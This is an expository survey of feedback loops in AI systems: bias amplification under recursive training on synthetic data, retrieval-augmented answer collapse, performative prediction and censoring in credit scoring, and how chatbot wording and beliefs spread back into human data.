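Shumailov and colleagues warn that a model could become less fair as it forgets rare cases, because these often concern marginalised groups. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot argued in *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024) that training on synthetic data amplifies bias. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin claim that bias grows before the usual signs of declining quality appear. If so, a developer who watched only those signs would miss the early growth in bias.

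The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote a synthetic set of the same size, which became its next training data. The researchers repeated this until they had completed five synthetic rounds, replacing the previous set each time.

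The researchers produced the biographies in two ways. In the seeded runs, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, so nearly half of the text was still human-written. In the few-shot runs, it received three real biographies from a profession and wrote a new one. The researchers also used two training methods. In the recursive regime, they kept training the same model. In the iterative regime, they used the latest model only to write the biographies, then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on them.

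Their main measure of bias is the equal-opportunity gap. The model reads a real biography and chooses between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, the researchers compare how often the model is right about men and about women. They average the 28 differences, in percentage points, giving extra weight to large ones. They also report a SOFA score, which rises when the probability of a stereotyped statement depends more on the gender it mentions. They measure general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

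The table shows the recursive runs, along with a control run that used only human biographies. Round 1 used human text in every case.

| Measure and run | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, human only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Gap, seeded | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Gap, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| SOFA, seeded | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
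| SOFA, few-shot | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity, human only | 16.1 | 15.0 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 12.0 | – |
| Perplexity, seeded | 16.1 | 13.6 | 12.8 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| Perplexity, few-shot | 16.1 | 13.9 | 12.6 | 11.8 | 11.5 | 11.3 |
| MMLU, human only | 42.1 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 36.3 | 34.6 | – |
| MMLU, seeded | 42.1 | 42.0 | 39.5 | 35.5 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
| MMLU, few-shot | 42.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 | 29.2 | 26.9 | 24.6 |

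The first synthetic round of the seeded run fits the claim, since the gap grew by 2.7 points while MMLU hardly moved. The order is less clear after that. The gap stayed between 15 and 16 for two more rounds while MMLU fell by more than six points, and then the gap jumped to 20.4. MMLU had dropped by ten points by the end of the run, which is too much to call quality stable.

Proskurina and colleagues also cite the falling perplexity as evidence that the model was still improving, but they measured it on each round's own training data. When a model trains on its own increasingly predictable text, its perplexity on that text will fall without the model getting any better at predicting human writing, so the drop in this experiment could even be a symptom of collapse.

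In the control run, MMLU was 34.6 after five rounds of training on human biographies alone, almost as low as the 33.8 in the seeded run. Most of the seeded run's decline therefore seems to come from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, whoever wrote them. Synthetic text did more damage in the few-shot run, where MMLU ended at the level of guessing. The gap in that run rose to 18.8 and then shrank almost to its starting value, but the model may not have become fairer, because its accuracy at recognising professions also fell, from 80% to 72%.

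The iterative runs give the claim better support. After five synthetic rounds, the seeded version had a gap of 17.9 and had lost only three points on MMLU, while the few-shot version had a gap of 18.9 and had lost about five points. But the seeded gap had already reached 17.5 after one round, so it looks more like a single jump than a bias that compounds. The few-shot gap did keep growing for a while, from 16.4 to a peak of 19.7.

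Gaps for single professions sometimes changed a lot. In the seeded recursive run, the model was at first 9 points better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and this gap grew to 43 points. For physicians, the difference went from 5 to 44 to 12 points in three consecutive rounds, so small changes in the overall gap could be noise. The model ended the same run slightly less biased on CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences.

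The most reliable finding is that the recursive runs on synthetic biographies showed a larger gap than the run on human ones in every round that had a control. The researchers simulated the whole training cycle with a small language model, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in commercial systems. They also discarded the older biographies each time and did not test whether keeping them would limit bias as it limits error. The healthcare section describes a similar experiment on medical text.

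### Collapse without retraining

A chatbot's output can also influence its later answers without retraining. Many chatbots can search the web for pages relevant to a question and add passages from them to the text the model reads before it answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the best video games of all time, turns the answer into an article and posts it. The next person who asks may get an answer based on that article. If a crawler later collects the article for training, it also becomes part of a text loop.

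In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this process 1,528 times, using 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In each round, a model answered a question ten times from a set of sources. The first round's sources were real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. The model then expanded one or more of its answers into articles, which became sources for the next round.

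Most of the questions asked for a comparison of named things, such as restaurants or products. Druck and Smith counted the answers to these as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same things. For other questions, every pair of answers they checked had to say essentially the same thing. About 8% of the simulations met these standards in the first round, before the model had seen any of its own articles, and 79.6% did by the end. In a control without such articles, the answers did not collapse.

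In the simulation about video games, some games appeared in all of the first ten answers and others in only one. By the fifth round, each game appeared in all ten answers or in none. *Half-Life* was in every answer at the start but in none by the tenth round. Repeated simulations of another question, about popular streamers on the video site Twitch, ended with different lists, so what remained depended partly on chance, as in the dialect example.

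Keeping the original sources did not prevent collapse. In the most realistic version of the simulation, the new articles were added to a pool with the original pages, and a search tool retrieved the ten most relevant passages for each round. About 75% of these simulations collapsed. Keeping old data alongside new protects a model in training because it learns from the whole collection, but a model that answers from search results receives only the passages the tool retrieves. The tool also retrieved the model's own articles more often than chance would predict.

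A single article could have a large effect. In one set of simulations, Druck and Smith replaced one of the five to ten sources, and the share of collapsed comparison questions rose from 3% to 23% in the next round. Replacing every source raised it to 29%. The model cited its own article 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other machine-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones.

Part of the reason is that the model's articles were more direct and better organised, at least according to GPT-5.2, which graded all the sources. But among sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited its own 38.2% of the time and the original pages 13.3%. Druck and Smith suspect self-preference, which can also affect hiring, as the employment section explains. Another possible explanation is that only the model's own articles began as answers to the exact question,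 an advantage the grades may not fully capture. The researchers did not test articles that a different model wrote in answer to the same question, which would help to separate the two explanations.

Nobody has shown that this kind of collapse is happening on the real web. A detector classified 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 as wholly or partly AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January, but Druck and Smith could not tell how many of those pages came from ChatGPT's own answers. Their simulations also added no new pages from anyone else. Real websites keep publishing, and search companies may already filter out near-duplicates. Both researchers work for Graphite Growth, which has its own tool for tracking chatbot prompts, and many of their questions are ones marketers care about.

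Search companies could try to exclude machine-written pages, but this would not catch every copy of a model's answer. A journalist might ask a chatbot for the ten best films and then write an article about them herself. A detector would correctly classify her text as human-written, although the model chose the films.

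## What happens when a model's decisions produce the next round of data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what happens when developers keep retraining a model whose forecasts change the outcomes it predicts. The theory, like most attempts to measure the effect, deals with predictive models such as credit scores.

### A forecast that makes itself true

Machine-learning theory usually assumes that a model has no effect on the population it describes. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption. They write θ for a model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the mix of people and outcomes that results from using the model. Each new model then fits the data that the last one helped to produce:

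θₜ₊₁ = the model with the smallest average error on D(θₜ).

Suppose 10% of a bank's borrowers would default at its basic interest rate. The bank charges more when it predicts more defaults, and the extra cost pushes some borrowers over the edge, so that

default rate = 0.10 + 0.5 × predicted rate.

The first model learns from people who paid the basic interest rate, so it predicts a default rate of 0.10. When the bank sets interest using that prediction, 15% of borrowers default. The retrained model predicts 0.15, and defaults rise to 17.5%. Each round adds half as much as the one before, until the prediction settles at 0.20 and matches the share of borrowers who default. An auditor who then compared forecasts with outcomes would find nothing wrong, although the default rate has doubled. Self-fulfilling predictions in medicine can pass accuracy checks in the same way (see the healthcare section).

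The result depends heavily on the coefficient b, which is 0.5 here. The prediction settles at 0.10/(1 − b), as long as that is a possible rate.

| b | First prediction | After one retraining | After two | After three | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 15% | 17.5% | 18.8% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 18% | 24.4% | 29.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

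When b reaches 1, every round adds ten percentage points to the default rate. No prediction can match its own outcome, because p = 0.10 + p has no solution. The rate climbs until it reaches its maximum of 100% after nine retrainings. With b at 0.8, the default rate settles at five times its original level.

When b is negative, the loop is self-correcting, like the hospital readmission forecast in the first section. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes an example in which a model flags people at high risk of long-term unemployment. Those people are then more likely to get a place on a training programme and, if the training works, they find a job sooner.

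### When retraining settles

Real models have many adjustable numbers, so Perdomo and colleagues needed a more general version of the rule that b must stay below 1. Their version uses three quantities.

The first is sensitivity, ε, which limits how much the data can change when the model changes. The earth mover's distance measures this change as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if both were piles of soil. The second is strong convexity, γ. If a model's average error is pictured as a bowl with the best-fitting model at the bottom, a large γ means the sides are steep, so the bottom is hard to shift. The third is smoothness, β, which limits how much the slope of the bowl can change when the data change.

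Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β,

and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. The bank's model has one adjustable number, and we can measure its error by the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Both γ and β are then 2, so the limit is 1, and ε is 0.5. This is why the distance to 0.20 halves each time, from 0.10 to 0.05 to 0.025.

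Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any of these conditions doesn't hold. In one of their examples, an event always happens if the model gives it a probability below one half, and never happens otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A traffic forecast could behave a little like this if it announced that a road was clear and every driver then took it.

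Economists debated this problem long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern dismissed economic forecasting in 1928 because publishing a forecast would change the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that forecasters could account for this effect. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still come true after it is published. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) extends the idea to machine learning, with predictors that shape the data and still make forecasts "computationally indistinguishable" from the true outcomes. Forecasts can therefore often be accurate even when they affect the outcome, but their accuracy is little evidence that they did any good.

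The theory also makes the simplifying assumption that a model produces the same data whenever an organisation uses it. In practice, the data can also depend on earlier models. For example, a borrower who defaulted under last year's model still has that default on file. The convergence theorem also doesn't cover the large neural networks behind language models, because their error, plotted against their parameters, doesn't form a single bowl.

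### A stable model may not be the best one

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would give the same model again. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error when each is tested on the data it would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data these models produce give no reason to change them.

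The bank's stable prediction of 0.20 has an average squared error of 0.16. If the bank predicted no defaults at all, 10% of borrowers would still default, but the error would be only 0.10 because defaults would be rarer and so easier to predict. The bank would not keep this model when it retrained, because it would see 10% of borrowers default and predict 0.10 next time. Its predictions would then rise toward 0.20 again.

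With b at 0.8, retraining settles at 0.50, where the squared error is 0.25, the highest that any constant prediction could have in the example. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar case, in which methods that look for a stable model arrive at the worst-performing one.

The optimal model isn't necessarily good for borrowers either. With b still at 0.8, the bank could predict that everyone will default. Its interest rates would then cause 90% of them to default, and its error would be 0.10, the same as if it had predicted no defaults. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "steering" for getting better results by pushing people towards more predictable outcomes. They distinguish it from learning, where the model fits existing patterns.

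A loop can also widen a gap between groups. Perdomo and colleagues give formulas for two groups whose outcomes move in the direction of their scores. If the groups start with outcome rates of 30% and 70%, and each rate rises or falls by a fifth of the group's score's distance above or below 50%, retraining settles at 25% and 75%. The optimal model would widen the gap slightly more, to about 23% and 77%.

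These distinctions matter less when the data respond only weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, the largest possible distance between a stable and an optimal model is proportional to ε, the strength of that response.

### People the model never learns about

So far the bank has lent to everyone at some price. Suppose it now refuses any group with a predicted default rate above 16%. In the original example, the second retraining puts the group's predicted rate at 17.5%, so the bank stops lending to it. Without loans, the group produces no new repayment data, so the estimate stays at 17.5% even though only 10% would default at the basic rate.

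This is the problem of selective labels from the first section. Because of it, a bank learns when it has wrongly approved someone, since the default shows up in its records, but gets no evidence when it has wrongly rejected someone. Predictive policing has a related problem, which the justice section explains with an urn model.

In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) use "censoring" for cases where a system keeps rejecting everyone with certain features, however often its owner retrains it. In lending, some of these people might have defaulted, but the lender can't tell which. Rejection also keeps people without a credit history from building one. The paper puts the number of Americans in this position at about 26 million.

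Censoring can happen even when the lender isn't prejudiced. In one of the paper's examples, 70 out of 100 people in a group have the good outcome, but the records wrongly show a bad one for 28 of those 70. The recorded success rate is therefore 42%, and a lender that requires 50% would reject the whole group. Even a temporary change, such as raising standards during a recession, can have the same effect, because the lender may lose all its data about a group and have no reason to lend to that group again later.

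Chien and colleagues also simulated 12 rounds of lending, with 100 new applicants in each. One group made up 15% of the population, and the starting data contained no successful borrowers from that group. The table shows the results for the basic version of the simulation. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

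| Starting data | Share of the group approved | AUC on the lender's own data | AUC on an unbiased sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 58.6% | 0.779 | 0.777 |
| No successful borrowers from the group | 0% | 0.795 | 0.671 |

The censoring model looked slightly better than the other one on the data a lender would actually have. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly warns that testing lending algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresents their accuracy and fairness for everyone who applied.

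In the simulation, randomly approving 1% of rejected applicants raised the unbiased AUC to 0.738, and the employment section describes a similar remedy for hiring. But this can be slow for small groups. If a lender rejects one member of a group in each round, it will wait 100 rounds on average before randomly approving one. Some of the people approved this way will default and damage their credit.

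When outcomes are known only for the people a model accepts, retraining can reinforce its mistakes even if the model doesn't affect anyone's behaviour. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with an extreme example. Every applicant would repay, but the model accepts only one type of applicant, a tenth of the total. The model is so simple that raising one type's score always lowers the other's. Each repayment therefore lowers the score of the other 90%, who continue to be rejected, whereas a model trained on everyone's outcomes would score both types equally. The researchers propose retraining on worst-case assumptions about the people whose outcomes are missing. In a lending simulation, this gave results close to those from training on every outcome.

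### When past bias favours the disadvantaged group

A model trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias instead of copying it. Rambachan and Roth (2020) call this bias reversal, and show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that under certain conditions, the more biased past decision-makers were against a group, the more the model favours that group.

Imagine two groups of loan applicants, A and B, who look the same on paper and have the same default rate of 10%. Loan officers notice something that the bank doesn't record, such as how well an applicant explains her budget. The half of each group that makes a good impression defaults 5% of the time, and the other half defaults 15%. The officers lend to everyone in group A but, because they are prejudiced against group B, lend only to its members who make a good impression.

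In the bank's records, the default rate is now 10% for group A and 5% for group B. A model trained on these borrowers will rate a new applicant from group B as safer than an otherwise identical applicant from group A. The result changes if the bank trains the model to predict something other than default.

| What the model predicts | Training data | Group A | Group B | Effect on group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
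| Repayment | Approved borrowers | 90% | 95% | Favoured |
| Approval by an officer | All applicants | 100% | 50% | Penalised |
| Approval followed by repayment | All applicants | 90% | 47.5% | Penalised |

The second model copies the officers' decisions. Rambachan and Roth note that this is common when companies automate hiring. The third model treats every rejected applicant as having failed to repay.

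The bias therefore reverses only if the model predicts real outcomes and learns only from cases where those outcomes are known. The officers must hold one group to a higher standard while judging both groups equally well, and they must use information that the model lacks. The bank must also record outcomes fairly. If it forgave late payments from group A but counted them as defaults for group B, the model could learn that bias. Leaving group membership out of the model can change the result in either direction, unless other features reveal it.

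Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on New York police records from 2008 to 2013, which include over 350,000 searches. In this setting, prejudice leads officers to search more African Americans. If officers search almost anyone from a group, they find contraband less often, and a model trained on the results learns that the group is low-risk. The researchers removed some searches from the data to imitate different levels of prejudice. As prejudice rose, a model trained on what searches found put fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while models trained on the decisions to search put more of them there. But the researchers chose which searches to remove using a rule that matched their theory, so the test doesn't show that this reversal happened in real policing.

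This is the strongest objection to the usual claim that bias feeds on itself, but it covers only one round of training on human decisions. If the bank in the loan example then lets the model decide, the model approves all of group B because it has no data on who makes a good impression. The group's default rate returns to 10%, and the next model treats both groups alike. The reversal also depends on having some approved borrowers from group B in the training data. If the officers had rejected everyone in the group, as some lenders once did with whole neighbourhoods, the bank would have the censoring problem instead.

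People may also change their behaviour, which Rambachan and Roth leave out. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, model people who decide whether to pay for a qualification. They do so if

w × (TPR − FPR) > C,

where w is the value of being accepted, C is the cost of qualifying, and TPR and FPR are the shares of qualified and unqualified people that the model accepts. Suppose acceptance is worth $10,000. If the model accepts 90% of qualified people in one group and 10% of unqualified ones, qualifying is worth $8,000. In a group where it accepts 60% and 30%, qualifying is worth only $3,000. A $5,000 course makes sense for the first group but not for the second. Fewer people in the second group then qualify, and the retrained model may become even worse at recognising those who do. In this theory,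 subsidising the cost of qualifying leads to better long-term results for the disadvantaged group.

### Effects measured in real use

The best recent evidence that a widely used score can help cause the outcome it predicts comes from US credit scoring. When someone applies for credit, the lender's check usually lowers their score a little, but the scoring rule counts several checks within 14 days as one. In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca compared people on either side of this cut-off. An extra counted check lowered scores by five points on average, although nothing else in the credit report had changed. Over the next two years, the default rate rose by 3.2 percentage points among people who already had serious negative marks, but did not rise among those with clean records.

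For this second group, Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. If we assume that the scores predict default accurately, this roughly corresponds to b = 0.13 in the bank example. A default rate of 10% would then settle at about 11.5%, which is much less than double, although the increase could be larger because 13% is a minimum. The study measured how a score affects borrowers, but not what a new scoring model learned from their defaults.

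A score can also help prevent the outcome it predicts. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised trial with 4,752 child-protection referrals in Northampton County, US. When supervisors saw a risk score, they arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and later referrals for maltreatment fell. The researchers found no sign that racial disparities widened. The trial didn't test whether a score retrained on these cases would underestimate the risk to similar children.

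The house-price estimates on the property website Zillow come closer to a complete loop. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) used sudden changes in Zillow's algorithm to separate the effect of its estimates from other influences on price. When an estimate rose by 1%, sellers raised their asking price by 0.733% on average. Zillow then used asking and sale prices to update its estimates for that home and similar ones nearby. The estimates therefore changed the market, which in turn changed later estimates, but the study didn't isolate the effect of retraining the algorithm.

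In the researchers' simulations, errors faded because each effect in the chain was smaller than one and the algorithm averaged prices across several homes. Real prices behaved similarly after the US declared a COVID-19 emergency in March 2020, and the initial disturbances to local markets disappeared within months. The estimates may even have helped some people, since a study described in Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market* found that they reduced socioeconomic inequality in housing in Pittsburgh.

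However, a bias that recurs in every round produces a larger error than a one-off mistake. Suppose each 1% error in Zillow's estimates led to a 0.733% error in the next ones. This assumption ignores the averaging, so it overstates the effect. A single 1% error would shrink to below 0.1% after eight rounds. But if the algorithm overvalued a neighbourhood by a further 1% every time, the total error would level off at about 3.7%.

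## How people carry a model's wording and beliefs back into the data

A user loop, in which people carry a model's influence into later training data, can spread opinions as well as phrases. Suppose thousands of people ask a chatbot whether to rent or buy a home, and most get similar advice. Some repeat it in their own posts, and the next model learns from those posts. Researchers have measured how models change people's words and judgments, but they have mostly had to simulate or infer how those changes affect the next model.

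### ChatGPT's favourite words

Speech is a cleaner test than writing of whether people have adopted a chatbot's wording, because they can't paste its text into a conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted talk. The latest version covers episodes up to April 2026. The researchers identified the words ChatGPT favours by having OpenAI's models edit human texts and looking for words that became more common. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list for the early models.

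Researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining the usage trends of other words that had followed a similar path before its release and that the models neither favoured nor avoided. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than estimated. The increase was 31% in business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly.

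The rise of "delve" had reversed by early 2026, when its use was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. People had started to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "boast", stayed more common. A user loop can therefore correct itself, at least when people notice the habit and dislike it.

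People often don't notice, however. In an experiment by the same team, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

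Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, also found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", were becoming more common in talks at machine-learning conferences. Neither study measured beliefs, and a podcast host can start saying "delve" without changing her beliefs. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer an independent anchor for training data, which would undermine Taori and Hashimoto's limit on bias. But a change in a few dozen words is weak evidence that people have stopped supplying the unusual facts and opinions that a model needs.

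### Learning a model's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on people's judgments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and decided whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. "More sad" was correct for exactly half the groups, but participants chose it 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 answers labelled 65% of new groups "more sad".

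The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", it showed the same 3-point bias. But when they trained it on random labels with that bias, it labelled every group "more sad". With no other pattern to learn, it always gave the more common answer, like the image tagger in the first section that labelled every healthcare worker a nurse.

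New participants then judged more faces. After each answer, they saw a second opinion and could change their minds. Glickman and Sharot focused mainly on the answers people gave before seeing the second opinion, since a change in those answers would mean people had learned the bias and were not just copying it. They also misled some participants about where the second opinions came from. For four groups of 50 people, the table compares their answers with those they gave before the second opinions began.

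| Source of the second opinion | What participants were told | Average rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | An AI | 6.4 points |
| Classifier | Another person | 3.9 points |
| People | An AI | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points (could be chance) |

In the first group, the share of "more sad" answers reached 61% by the final block of trials. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11% of disagreements with a person. This was partly because the classifier's answers were more biased. The people who supplied the human opinions had seen earlier participants' answers, but their bias had stayed at about 5 points. Participants also learned more from the same answers when they thought an AI had produced them.

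The experiment stopped before completing a second cycle. A classifier trained on the final group's answers would have started with about twice as much human bias as the first one, but Glickman and Sharot didn't train it. They also didn't test whether the effect outlasted the session.

Another of their experiments used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

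An accurate model can improve people's judgment in the same way. In one task, 120 participants estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. After practice with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised participants' own estimates by about 2 points. The two algorithms influenced participants equally relative to their starting performance, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

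### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that repeated influence between people and language models will eventually leave a population confident in false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. They support this with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

The mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone takes a new, imperfect measurement in each round. Users share their beliefs with the AI, which combines them and reports the result to everyone. Users then count their own beliefs twice. If a user believes the number is about 12, the AI's answer partly reflects that belief, but she treats it as independent confirmation. She becomes more confident, and the AI learns from her again.

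Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ how much each user trusts the AI, where 1 means as much as they trust themselves. Each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies their borrowed confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this value is below 1, the group converges on the truth. Above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so new measurements soon have almost no effect and the group stays close to whatever its early measurements suggested. With 100 users, this happens whenever λ₁ and λ₂ are both above 0.1.

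How easy that threshold is to cross depends on how the AI combines beliefs. In the model, it adds up everyone's confidence, so a larger group makes lock-in easier. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ to be above 1, meaning users would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to discount each opinion more heavily in a larger group. The theorem also shows only that the group never reaches exactly the right number, not how far off it will be. The early average of many independent measurements might be quite close.

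The simulation used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. One topic was whether people would remember the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring earlier. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had summarised all their opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average opinion about Ginsburg rose from near 0.5 to near 0.9 over 200 rounds. Opinions on the other three topics also converged near one end of the scale.

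The simulation shows that this kind of loop can remove disagreement, but its design made convergence likely. The simulated people had instructions to trust the authority and received no new evidence. One language model played every part, so its own leanings may also have determined where opinions ended up. The authority was never retrained and only read the latest opinions.

### Less variety after new GPT versions

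The real-world test used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over roughly a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted concepts from the conversations and grouped related ones on the branches of a tree. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

They measured variety by picking pairs of concepts from users' messages and finding the smallest branch of the concept tree that contained both. The score ranges from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. In a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair held 1,000 concepts.

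If the hypothesis is right, variety should fall over time, and fall faster after a new model version that has learned from more recent human data. Support for the first prediction was mixed, as variety on moral, political and religious topics fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The second prediction had stronger support. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards after each of the three version changes in the dataset, though the other measures of variety on these topics gave no clear result for the last change.

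The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the change didn't come from different people joining the site, and adjusted for language, date and other characteristics. In all six variants of this analysis, new model versions were associated with less variety, but only two results were statistically significant. The result for the main measure fell just short of significance, with a p-value of 0.07.

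Several other explanations remain possible:

- **Other events:** Something else may have changed at about the same time. The method assumes that other influences change smoothly, and Qiu and colleagues warn that it can go wrong with data collected over time.
- **Different uses:** People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to another. The researchers raise this as a partial explanation for the opposite trends in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.
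- **Changes in the product:** A new version may be better at some tasks or decline more requests. Either could change what people ask, even if the developer had trained it on no new user data.
- **Users leaving:** People who find the answers repetitive may stop using the site. Following individual users reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

According to an earlier abstract of *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, falling variety in ChatGPT data prompted the study, so the test was also not a fresh check of a prediction. The topics in people's messages are only a rough guide to their beliefs. Someone who asks ten questions about one election may be more open-minded than someone who asks about ten different issues.

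WildChat gives early evidence that users' messages changed around new model releases, but it doesn't show that retraining on users' beliefs caused the change. AI companies could test this better by randomly assigning users to different versions of a chatbot and following them over time.

### One AI for everyone

A shared AI could also help people pool what they know. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, asked when it would do so. In their model, each person starts with one independent piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages the opinions of their contacts. An AI collects everyone's opinions and adds its own summary to the mix:

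AI's next output = ρ × its last output + (1 − ρ) × average of current opinions

Each person's next opinion = (1 − β) × average of contacts' opinions + β × AI's output

A low ρ means the AI updates quickly, and β is how much a person relies on the AI. The average in the first line can weight some groups more than others, as training data do.

Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority group, and people are five times as likely to be in contact with a member of their own group as with a member of the other. If everyone's evidence is equally good, the majority should have 67% of the influence on the final opinion. Without the AI, it has 76%, because its members mostly hear one another. The next table applies the paper's formula to an AI that weights the two groups by size.

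| Reliance on the AI (β) | Majority's influence, fast AI (ρ = 0.1) | Majority's influence, slow AI (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in both groups | 72% | 69% |
| 5% in the majority, 90% in the minority | 80% | 72% |

The slow AI helps in both cases because it keeps much of its first summary, which it made when people's opinions were still independent. The fast AI mostly repeats recent opinions, which the majority has already influenced. If the minority relies heavily on the fast AI, the outcome is worse than with no AI.

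Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for strongly divided societies. If the AI updates faster than a threshold, essentially no single choice of training weights improves on having no AI across every level of division and reliance they consider. Slower updating makes such a choice possible. Giving the minority extra weight isn't a reliable fix, because it can overcorrect when the groups are well mixed and backfire when they hardly talk to each other.

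The researchers also compare one general AI with several specialised ones, each trained on the opinions of people with first-hand knowledge of its topic. The specialised systems improve learning on every topic, and replacing them with a general one makes learning worse on at least one topic. This advantage assumes that developers can identify who has first-hand knowledge. The researchers' model also leaves out new evidence that arrives after the start and anything the AI might know beyond people's opinions.

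### When people stop finding things out

Even accurate answers could reduce what people know collectively. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor who needs general knowledge about stocks and bonds as well as facts about her own finances. People usually learn both together, and what they learn about the general subject can benefit others. If an AI gives her good personal advice, she may not study the subject, and other people lose what she would have contributed.

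Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, show mathematically that relying on AI advice could eventually eliminate general knowledge. This can happen only if the advice is accurate enough and people sharply reduce their own effort in response. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses the second condition, which summaries of the theory often omit. Better ways of sharing human discoveries make the collapse less likely.

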